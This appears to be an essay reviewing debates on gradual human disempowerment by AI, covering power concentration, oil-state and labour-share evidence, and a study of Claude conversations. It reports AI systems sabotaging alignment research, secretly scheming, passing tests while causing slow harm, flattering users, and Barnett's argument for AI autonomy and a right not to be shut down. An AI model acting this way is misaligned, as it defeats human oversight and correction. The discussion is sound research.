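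The economics supports the first half of this claim. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that once AI can do all work, the long-run distribution of income depends only on who owns capital. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that grew into *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI that replaces labour will entrench existing powers and make them more effective.

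*Redistributive Policies* compares two remedies. Governments could give everyone a share of the capital, or they could tax capital and pay everyone an income. Both can produce the same after-tax distribution of income, but under the tax the original owners keep the capital, and the payments have to grow as fast as capital income. The owners would have a reason to lobby for the payments to grow more slowly. If the payments started at 20 per cent of national income and grew by 15 per cent a year while the economy grew by 20 per cent, they would fall to less than 6 per cent of national income after 30 years.

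Davidson sketched a way to avoid this annual struggle. The state would give everyone money from AI taxes and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, which wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year. They would still depend on the state to enforce their ownership, but cutting a payment is usually easier than confiscating property.

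Concentrated power can itself be a catastrophe, but only if other things also go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from concentrated power has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why people fail to correct it. A small ruling group might quarrel, share its wealth or die out, and each of these would give other people a chance to regain influence. Total disempowerment would remove those chances too.

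Kulveit thinks Davidson overestimates how much control leaders have over their institutions. A prime minister or chief executive has to serve the interests of the state or company to keep the job, and Kulveit thinks they often serve it more than they control it. The United Kingdom's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say over what it collects or how the government spends the money. A government's AI could similarly serve the state while officials only signed what it produced.

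He presents this as a dilemma. If the government's AI systems serve the state in general, no human may have real power over them. If they serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would fight that change. Davidson asked why officials who could see they were losing power would not adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

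One commenter objected that British kings lost power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. If AI systems gained power in a similar way, it would look more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control. The commenter granted that persuasion also mattered, because some kings and aristocrats read writers who favoured popular government and gave up power willingly.

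Davidson and Kulveit disagree about culture for similar reasons. Davidson argues that people with money will still decide which culture sells, even if AI produces nearly all of it. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want. He believes that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money in India and Pakistan influence American political discussion and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answers that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture. But another participant notes that people already produce clickbait for money, so human ownership doesn't guarantee that culture will serve its audience.

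Another critic asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ended with AI systems in power against every human's wishes while people starved. He could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why a politician could not win by promising to feed people. Critch's production web comes closest to such a story, and Christiano raised much the same objection to it. Kulveit and his co-authors have not fully filled this gap, which is the main reason to consider power concentration better supported than total disempowerment.

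### Advice from aligned AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that people would lose control if they could reliably align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Before handing a company over to AI, its directors could ask an AI adviser what would happen. If the adviser predicted that no human would remain in control, they would change the plan. Shareholders do not want to end up dead or powerless, and they could vote to prevent that. Each person could also have an AI representative to invest and negotiate for them.

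Greenblatt thinks some humans would stay in charge even if people did not cooperate, because owners and leaders would selfishly want to keep their power. Those humans could cheaply keep everyone else alive. He estimates that feeding the world would cost around 1 per cent of its economic output, a share that would fall as the economy grew. But he added, "I don't think the typical person should find this reassuring." His argument allows for extreme inequality, and he considers it fairly plausible that more than half of humanity could die in conflicts during the transition.

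A critic asked Greenblatt to imagine two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The critic expected team A to survive, though without people in power. Greenblatt replied that an aligned AI could pursue power just as effectively for team B and leave people to decide only how the resources are finally used. Keeping people in charge would then put team B at almost no disadvantage.

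He also worked through a case in which nobody has yet solved alignment. Company B's lead over company A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months. If B didn't need to delay for alignment work, it would win half the time. If it spends one month on alignment, it wins only when its lead was more than a month, which is a third of the time. If that work succeeds half the time, B wins with aligned AI a sixth of the time.

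That is a heavy loss, but B suffers it only once. Greenblatt identified this as a central disagreement, because he thought a single delay could achieve something useful, whereas the critic expected alignment to keep slowing people down. A group of careful companies that loses 10 per cent of its market share once and then keeps pace with its rivals still has 90 per cent of its original share a century later, whereas a group that falls behind by 1 per cent every year has only 37 per cent left.

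Competition could also push people out of their jobs. Two companies might each spend $10,000 a month on labor. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the rest, while the other employs ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the second company. Greenblatt did not dispute that people could lose their jobs this way, but somebody still owns the second company, and that person has not lost control.

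### Why good advice might not be enough

An AI adviser can warn people where a race is heading but still be unable to stop it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, imagined that half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to protect human oversight, while the other half refuse because they think the idea is stupid. The race continues because those who refuse can gain an advantage by removing oversight. Greenblatt's argument from self-interest does not solve this problem, since every company in the race may be acting to protect its own position.

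Davidson thinks cooperation would be easier than this suggests, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and each could punish another for breaking an agreement. But he also says that one country's AI might have to inspect the code and training data of another's to confirm that it would keep a promise. The countries might refuse to allow this, for fear that the inspector would pass secrets to its own side.

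Advice also depends on what people want from it. Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not supply wisdom they lack. A minister may care more about avoiding embarrassment this month than about preventing a disaster in ten years, and an obedient AI would help the minister avoid embarrassment. Byrnes thought that if American officials had used such assistants early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many might have asked how to follow the rules that restricted testing, and too few how to change them.

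Developers could build AI that gives more weight to a person's considered, long-term wishes. As Byrnes recognised, the developers would then be deciding for people which of their wishes matter most, which takes some control away from them. Such an AI might protect people better than an obedient one, but only if its developers chose well.

Kulveit also suggested that the adviser may not be free to help. He imagined an AI that politely tells a user that people are gradually losing power and that the remedy is a massive reform of government. It then declines to explain how to achieve this, because advice that might destabilise the government would be illegal and other AI systems are monitoring it. It offers mental health advice instead. The AI in this example is honest and does what its developers intended, but it doesn't give the user the help that matters.

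Greenblatt expects at least some powerful people to get honest advice before the institutions they run can mislead them. This is more plausible for the head of an AI company than for an ordinary voter, so it is also a reason to expect power to become concentrated. Ordinary people might keep some influence if they had access to advisers that neither a government nor a company could censor.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025) describes eight ways people could permanently lose control even if they knew how to build powerful AI systems that always shut down on request. Several do not require anyone to be deceived. Owners might decide that AI systems deserve moral consideration and give up the ability to shut them down. Parliament might grant AI systems a right not to be switched off, or hospitals and food supplies might depend on them so heavily that nobody dares to shut them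 down. A company that shut down its systems could also lose business to rivals that never did, so companies would have the ability to shut systems down but not use it.

People could still escape from this last situation if they managed to shut the systems down together, so *The many paths* does not count it as permanent disempowerment while that remains possible. Fully solving the problem of shutting down individual systems would still be valuable, since an agreement to stop is useless if the systems don't shut down when told to.

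### Partly aligned AI

Davidson concedes that AI systems that are neither fully aligned nor openly hostile pose a distinct danger. They might do well on tasks that people can check and never seek power, yet still fail to tell people uncomfortable truths or represent their interests. Christiano's "whimper" scenario falls roughly in this category. But Davidson doubts that this state would last the years that gradual disempowerment would take.

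His reason is that people would set millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, to work on alignment. If these systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they were sabotaging the work, they would be the power-seeking systems that people already worry about. Either way, the intermediate state would disappear.

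Davidson allows for an exception in which the systems might sabotage nothing and still make little progress, because nobody can say precisely what people would want on reflection, or because companies choose not to make their products truthful. He imagines around 20 leading AI companies competing to sell products that flatter their users. In this scenario, truthful AI makes a company's own plans look bad, so the company gradually stops offering it, and eventually even its managers have no honest adviser. He finds this story more convincing than he had expected, although he thinks employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

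One of Kulveit's co-authors said the situation might also persist because companies could know how to align AI but choose not to, since aligned systems performed worse and customers preferred the faster ones. Another participant suggested that AI might appear perfectly aligned in every test and cause harm only over many years. Millions of AI researchers would help with these problems only if someone chose to use their results, or could recognise a failure that took decades to appear.

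Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment would be slow enough that people could wait and respond once they understood it better. That is a reasonable way to set priorities if people keep their influence until the danger becomes clear. It is riskier if disempowerment also weakens their ability to respond, because governments would become less able to act as the evidence improved.

### Organised resistance

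People might fight back long before they lost control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's perfect storm include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out feedback in which harm provokes a response that reduces it.

According to Jedlička, the response begins with how people interpret events. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if its accounts were sound. Workers who believe that AI is taking their jobs may act on that belief even when their company made cuts for other reasons. Predictions of disempowerment can also change what people do, and may alarm them enough to prevent it.

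He expects two blocs to form in some countries. "AI-loyalists" would include the companies, their employees and others whose living depends on AI. Their opponents would be people who had lost work or independence because of it. He sees early signs of such a movement in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which was partly about AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

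Jedlička also doubts that events would unfold the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies and public debate more tightly. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. Such a change could halt or redirect AI development.

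His criticism is fair but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's scenario does include riots and resistance to surveillance, though they mostly make matters worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers a revolution but assumes that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Both works also propose remedies, but neither explains when people would demand them or how likely they would be to succeed.

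The omission matters most for the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Suppose the world has five large blocs, and each has an 80 per cent chance of losing control of its institutions. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that all five would lose control would be only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). But each bloc's outcome would affect the others. A bloc that restrained AI might fall behind economically and militarily, and then give up its restraint or lose its independence. Or it might succeed and encourage people elsewhere to copy it.

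The timing of resistance is just as important. If people rebel when AI does 30 per cent of essential work, the workers who do the rest can still halt the economy by striking. Once AI does 95 per cent, a strike would achieve much less. A slow, comfortable decline could therefore be more dangerous than sudden mass unemployment, because people might not resist until they have little leverage left.

Resistance does not always succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect on the spread of machinery. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden upheaval. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the final outcome is still open and could be reform, civil war or dictatorship.

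### Loss of control and loss of welfare

Davidson questions the assumption behind this dispute, that people should want to stay in control. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might govern better on their behalf. He compares human control in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand over power to aligned AI could be a serious mistake.

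People can hand over decisions without giving up control. A patient who lets a surgeon operate can still choose another surgeon, and she gets what she wants more reliably than if she operated on herself. But if she could never dismiss the surgeon, she would have no way to correct a mistake in trusting him. Davidson's argument is strongest when people have very good evidence that the AI is aligned, or can still take the power back.

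The economist Matthew Barnett goes further and defends a future in which AI systems have their own goals and people lose most of their influence. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humanity's share of wealth and decision-making declines but people keep their rights and may become much richer. He would not call disempowerment peaceful if AI systems impoverished people by taking their wealth, or made the planet too hot for humans.

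Barnett draws a different lesson from Millidge's comparison. Aristocrats lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, yet many of them prospered by investing in industry, and most other people became better off. He also argues that being made of silicon is no reason to deny freedom to a sophisticated mind with preferences of its own. We let children grow up and become powerful, and we would be horrified if someone engineered a human being to be only a servant. He adds that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to rebel.

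One commenter asked how AI systems would become rich, since the aristocrats' rivals rose by earning money, whereas AI wages might only cover running costs. Barnett answered that some AI systems would end up with independent goals because alignment is difficult. Others might outlive their owners. For example, an AI that had served a billionaire might keep pursuing his aims after he died. Such wealth would have no living human beneficiary, like the 1 per cent in the ownership example.

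Barnett put his argument to Kulveit and colleagues within hours after they announced the paper in January 2025. When another reader asked what would protect people, he replied that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, and that laws keep us safe. The reader doubted that laws could bind a superintelligence, and asked whether chimpanzees could have used a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. The law protects individuals today partly because people have roughly equal abilities and all benefit from it. Humans and much more capable AI systems might not all benefit from it.

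The peaceful disempowerment Barnett describes is nearly the same as what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment and classifies as an existential catastrophe. The two sides could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to prevent it. One critic of Barnett objected that any takeover looks acceptable once people decide to value whoever wins.

In April 2024 Barnett had made a related complaint about the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He thought the word "disempowerment" failed to separate very different outcomes, including one in which people receive "less than 1% of world income" but have a high standard of living. Dung replied that he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, though he considered both kinds of outcome important.

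The good outcome may also not last. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people are unlikely to survive for long once AI systems control the future and a growing share of its resources. He knows of no good solution. If he is right, people who lose control would probably lose their welfare later too, because they could no longer protect it.

"Control" also needs a clear definition. *The many paths* defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing the ability to "meaningfully exert any influence over the state and direction of civilisation". One reader pointed out that even today, a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably make a company switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company. People do not have complete control now, so a useful measure would have to compare their future influence with what they have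 today.

### Estimates of the chances

Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved. He guesses they are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". Their probability therefore depends on how likely those alternatives are. Someone who put the chance of extreme power concentration at 20 per cent, and applied the comparison to each alternative separately, would put total disempowerment with aligned AI at 2 per cent.

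A participant in another discussion of the paper put the chance of "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy" at "40%-ish". He gave 20 per cent for AI systems that secretly scheme against people, and about 10 per cent for a direct takeover once developers had taken precautions. His 40 per cent combines gradual disempowerment and power concentration, which Davidson treats separately, so he could still agree with Davidson that nearly all of the danger comes from power concentration.

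A commenter elsewhere expected "90% disempowerment and 30% extinction" if AGI arrived within the next few years. The extinction figure is much lower because the commenter believed an AI civilisation would probably decide not to kill everyone. All three estimates are personal judgements with different conditions attached, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also don't measure how bad each outcome would be. Barnett could accept the 90 per cent figure without being alarmed, provided the disempowerment was peaceful.

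## What the record of states and economies shows

Forecasts of disempowerment depend heavily on the premise that institutions look after people because they need them. Researchers can't test this directly, because every society still needs human labour. But they can study oil-funded rentier states, a precedent cited both by Kulveit and colleagues and in the theory of the intelligence curse. They can also use economic statistics to check whether workers' share of income is already shrinking.

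### Oil exports and democracy

Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a percentage of national output. He then tested whether oil-reliant states were less democratic five years later than other states, controlling for income, the earlier democracy score, the share of Muslims in the population, the year, and OECD membership.

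Oil-reliant states became less democratic. When reliance on oil was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between states), the democracy score was 0.49 points lower. For a state as reliant as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of output, the score was about 1.5 points lower. The drop was largest in poor countries. In Ross's model, when a country of 20 million people discovers $10 billion of oil a year, its score falls by 0.93 points if its average income was $800 beforehand, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

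Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs many more people for each dollar of exports, and the money mostly goes to private owners instead of the state. This contrast supports the premise, although it can't show whether people's labour or their taxes matter more.

Ross also examined how oil might affect democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces. Ross considered these results suggestive because the data on taxes and armies were incomplete.

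### The dispute over cause

Oil and autocracy could be correlated even if oil does not cause autocracy. A badly governed country may develop little other industry and so rely on oil even if its deposits are modest. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with itself at different times. Its religion, geography and colonial past hardly change, so they cannot explain changes in its democracy score. Ross reported in a footnote that when he ran his model this way, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

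Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, took the same approach with records going back to 1800. Their main analysis covered 163 countries and found no sign that oil income led to less democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant states individually. Higher resource income went with less democracy in eight of them and more democracy in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

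*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. It pointed out that a study of oil states alone has no control group. Those states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil did so much faster. Similarly, a patient may recover while taking a harmful drug, but more slowly than patients who never took it.

They also argued that for most of the period governments did not receive the oil money. Foreign companies kept much of it until the 1970s, when many producing countries nationalised their oil industries. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of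 oil producers, and at five times the rate of those that earned over $500 a person from oil.

The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Even with the 1984 date, Andersen and Ross estimate that oil income explains only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores among authoritarian producers.

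The oil evidence applies most directly to a government that collects most of its revenue from AI. Nationalising an oil field changed who received the money, but the field needed about as many workers as before. If AI companies pay little tax, a government will still depend on its other taxpayers, and it will be the companies that no longer need people.

### When oil income falls

If governments neglect citizens they do not need, they should become more accountable when they need those citizens again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries where oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic.

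Many countries were becoming more democratic in those decades, so Andersen and colleagues compared each of the 36 with the group's general trend. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about 9 percentage points above that trend. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 points for the larger producers among them, though there were only six of these. Before the peak, the countries showed no such improvement.

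Other changes fit the theory. In the 27 countries with data, government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of national output over the decade after the peak. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not respond with more violence, and after about ten years state violence fell sharply. Some other event that coincided with the peaks could explain these changes, though Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely. Even after their gains, the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

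Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil's political curse, if there is one, exists almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They believe survivorship bias distorts the comparison, because the data include only the small Gulf principalities that lasted as independent states. Elsewhere, Mexico and Indonesia became democracies at the end of the twentieth century despite being major oil producers. Ross's estimate of oil's effect shrank by about 60 per cent when he treated the Arabian Peninsula as a special case, but remained statistically significant.

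*Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) finds no robust long-run effect of oil on democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pools earlier studies and finds that oil is associated with less democracy overall, but that the relationship varies considerably between regions and kinds of institutions. The most defensible reading is that oil money has made some autocracies last longer since governments began to collect it. This is a much weaker claim than a general law that governments abandon citizens they do not need.

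### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is. Masi and Ricciuti found that oil discoveries reduced democracy in the long run in most of the cases they studied, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. This is encouraging because many of the countries that lead in AI have long-established elections and courts. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, and fuel exports were worth only about 13 per cent of the country's output in 1995, compared with 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Norway's experience therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large oil income, but not what would happen to Norwegians' votes if nobody needed their work.

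The Gulf monarchies support the premise less than they first appear to. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have little say in who governs them, yet they receive public-sector jobs, health care and cheap electricity. Foreigners make up most of the population in all three and do most private-sector work, but they have far fewer rights than citizens, and the authorities can deport them. If states simply served the people whose labour they needed, these three would treat migrants better than citizens.

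One explanation is that a state can need workers as a group without needing any particular worker. An employer can replace a migrant who complains, so the migrant has little bargaining power. A ruler cannot easily replace his citizens, who include the families he relies on for support and could cause serious trouble if they turned against him. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and benefits. This suggests that fear of unrest helps sustain such payments. A government with AI-run police might have less reason to fear unrest.

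The citizens live comfortably but have little political influence, which resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Ross likewise observed that oil-rich governments can subsidise education and health care generously while using their money to discourage dissent. A state may therefore go on providing welfare long after people have lost control of it, so the record of oil states gives little support to the claim that people who lose influence will also have their needs neglected.

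But oil states have always needed some people. They need their own officials and soldiers, and they need foreign customers, whose economies still run on human labour. If AI removed all these needs at once, it could weaken citizens far more than oil has, though we can't tell from oil states how much more.

### Taxes, armies and the vote

Historians and political scientists have traced the growth of representation in early modern England and France to rulers' need to raise taxes. Taxpayers wanted a say in return. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, extend this argument to labour and military service. They add that the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

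The evidence on taxes is mixed. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. In Ross's data, the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he allowed two or three years for a tax change to take effect, so people seem to react to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

Military service can strengthen soldiers' claim to a vote, and wars have sometimes led states to extend the vote. In 1918, at the end of a war fought largely by conscripts, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for the Vietnam War. But Prussia also relied on conscripts, and from 1849 to 1918 it gave richer taxpayers' votes far more weight. A large army can also help a ruler refuse soldiers'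 claim to a vote. Among the states Ross studied between 1985 and 1995, those with a larger share of their workers in the armed forces were less democratic.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave more weight to revolt in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). A ruling elite threatened by hungry crowds could promise them cheap bread for ten years, but it would have little reason to keep the promise once the crowds had gone home. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then enforce it themselves.

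Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this idea in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat that each European government faced between 1820 and 1938. Governments were more likely to extend the vote when the threat was higher, and there was some evidence that war also led to reform. Other forces mattered too, since women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893 and in Swiss federal elections in 1971 without having served as conscripts or threatened a revolution.

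If AI systems could do soldiers' work and prevent any revolt, elites would lose two of their reasons to share power. The immediate effect might be greatest in countries where people cannot vote freely, because their rulers would have less reason to allow free elections. Taking the vote away from people who already have it is harder, because they can use it to defend themselves, and judges and officials may refuse to help. Such refusals would offer less protection if AI replaced the officials too.

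### Employees' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, US employees received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits made up a record share, as International Business Times reports in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

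Employees received 49.5 per cent of US gross domestic income in 1929, according to *Shares of gross domestic income*, a table from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The economy needed human labour for nearly everything that year, but many farmers and shopkeepers worked for themselves, and this measure counts only employees. A share below half therefore does not prove that an economy has begun to do without people.

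Kulveit and colleagues used a different measure when they wrote in early 2025 that labour's share had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Their measure comes from the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis, and FRED lists it as labour's share of gross domestic product. It includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Subtracting 49.6 from 60 would wrongly suggest that labour's share had fallen by about ten percentage points in under two years.

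The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes another measure, which covers businesses outside farming and also includes an estimate for the self-employed.

| Measure | Whose work it counts | Share of what | Figure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Employees | All domestic income | 49.6 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees and the self-employed | Output of non-farm businesses | 52.8 (second quarter of 2026) |
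| Groningen and Davis | Employees and the self-employed | Gross domestic product | About 60 (cited in early 2025) |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the US labor share shows the long decline most clearly. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr says the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Popular Information puts it at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. The latest figure, 52.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, is the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

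Most of the fall came before AI could have had much effect. Scheid (2026) puts the share at 55.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, down 8.6 points over about 25 years. It then fell another 2.5 points in little more than a year. The recent decline looks much faster, though these figures come from different releases and the Bureau revises its estimates.

### Explanations other than AI

Scheid attributes part of the latest fall to AI, and in January Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst who blamed automation more generally. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) points instead to workers' bargaining position, which has weakened since the pandemic, when employers struggled to hire. Economists have also blamed the longer decline on competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable large companies.

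Weak bargaining can reduce labour's share even if no machine replaces anyone. Suppose output per hour rises by 2.1 per cent in a year, but hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell, rises by only 1.1 per cent. A labour share of 53 per cent would then fall to about 52.5 per cent.

Housing could also explain part of the fall in employees' share of domestic income. National accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and count this rent as income. ITIF, a technology think tank, calculates that rental income grew by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent. It attributes the difference to a shortage of new homes. But the Bureau's measure, which leaves out owner-occupied homes, has fallen too, so housing cannot be the whole explanation.

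AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing workers. If employees receive $50 of an economy's $100 of income and a new data centre earns its owners another $5, employees still receive $50, but their share falls to 47.6 per cent. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and other capital.

### Adoption and productivity

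About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Fortune cites in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). This does not suggest that AI has replaced labour on a large scale, since the figure counts a company that drafts emails with AI as well as one that has automated a whole department.

If AI were doing much of people's work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, a November release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average annual growth since the 1940s. The much higher figure of 4.9 per cent that Fortune reported in January was an annualised rate, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if all four quarters matched one good quarter. Productivity actually grew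 by about 1.2 per cent in that quarter.

These national averages could hide rapid replacement of workers in a few occupations, and companies may need years to reorganise their work around AI. Even so, it is hard to attribute most of the recent fall in labour's share of income to machines that do people's jobs.

The fall may still matter politically. In September, Fortune (2026) pointed out that if growth mainly benefits the owners of data centres, tax revenue and the number of voters who gain from a boom may grow much more slowly than the economy. Governments would then have to tax capital more heavily or manage with less revenue. If they chose to tax AI companies, they would become a little more like oil states.

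### An economy that can run without workers

No statistics yet cover full automation, but economic models can describe it. In Restrepo's model, computers can do all valuable work, but the supply of computing power takes time to grow. The economy eventually automates all the "bottleneck" work that it needs to keep growing, though people may keep some of the "supplementary" work that it could do without. A person's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same job.

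A simplified version with invented numbers shows why wages can stay the same while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Suppose computers and people each do half of all work today and each earn 1 unit of income. Computing power then grows by 20 per cent a year, while the number of workers and the value of each unit of work stay the same. After 20 years, computers earn about 38 units and people still earn 1, so labour's share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

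A family that owns an average share of the computers is now about 20 times richer, while a family that owns none has the same income as before. The family without computers would be worse off if competition from machines raised the price of land or energy. As in the Korinek and Suh simulation, the outcome depends on who owns the machines and on whether some essential work always needs people.

The model does not include voters, armies or parliaments, so it cannot settle the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit over whether people could keep what they own.

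The evidence from oil states suggests that citizens have less influence over a government that needs them less, though the effect is moderate and depends on existing institutions. The labour-share figures concern an earlier step, AI's effect on people's economic importance, but AI is only one of several plausible causes of the changes in labour share. Neither kind of evidence shows that disempowerment would be permanent. Many oil states became more democratic as their production declined, but computing power need not run out as an oil field does, and no society has yet had to defend its freedoms after its people's labour stopped mattering to the economy.

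## What studies of AI use show

Statistics on wages and taxes can show whether institutions still need people's work, but not whether people still use their own judgement at work. An official who approves everything an AI system recommends earns the same salary as one who checks every case. In 2026 several research groups studied more directly how people defer to AI in private life, in politics and in their jobs.

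### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest of these studies, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers worked for Anthropic when the study appeared. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

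The study is about situational disempowerment, which occurs when a person's beliefs become less accurate, or their judgements and actions no longer reflect their own values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. She might know the facts but let the chatbot decide for her that jobs matter more than wildlife, which would distort her judgement. Or she might care about the forest but submit a comment written by the chatbot that does not express her position, which would distort her action. Losing a skill does not count as disempowerment on its own. For example, someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want.

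Situational disempowerment is narrower than disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues use the term. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is not situationally disempowered, although he has very little influence over anything.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for reality distortion was mild if the chatbot failed to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. Opus also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment to the chatbot and personal vulnerability.

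| Finding | Share of conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01 and 0.1 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01 and 0.1 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048 |
| Signs that a user had taken a distorted action | 0.018 |
| Signs that a user had made a distorted value judgement | None found |

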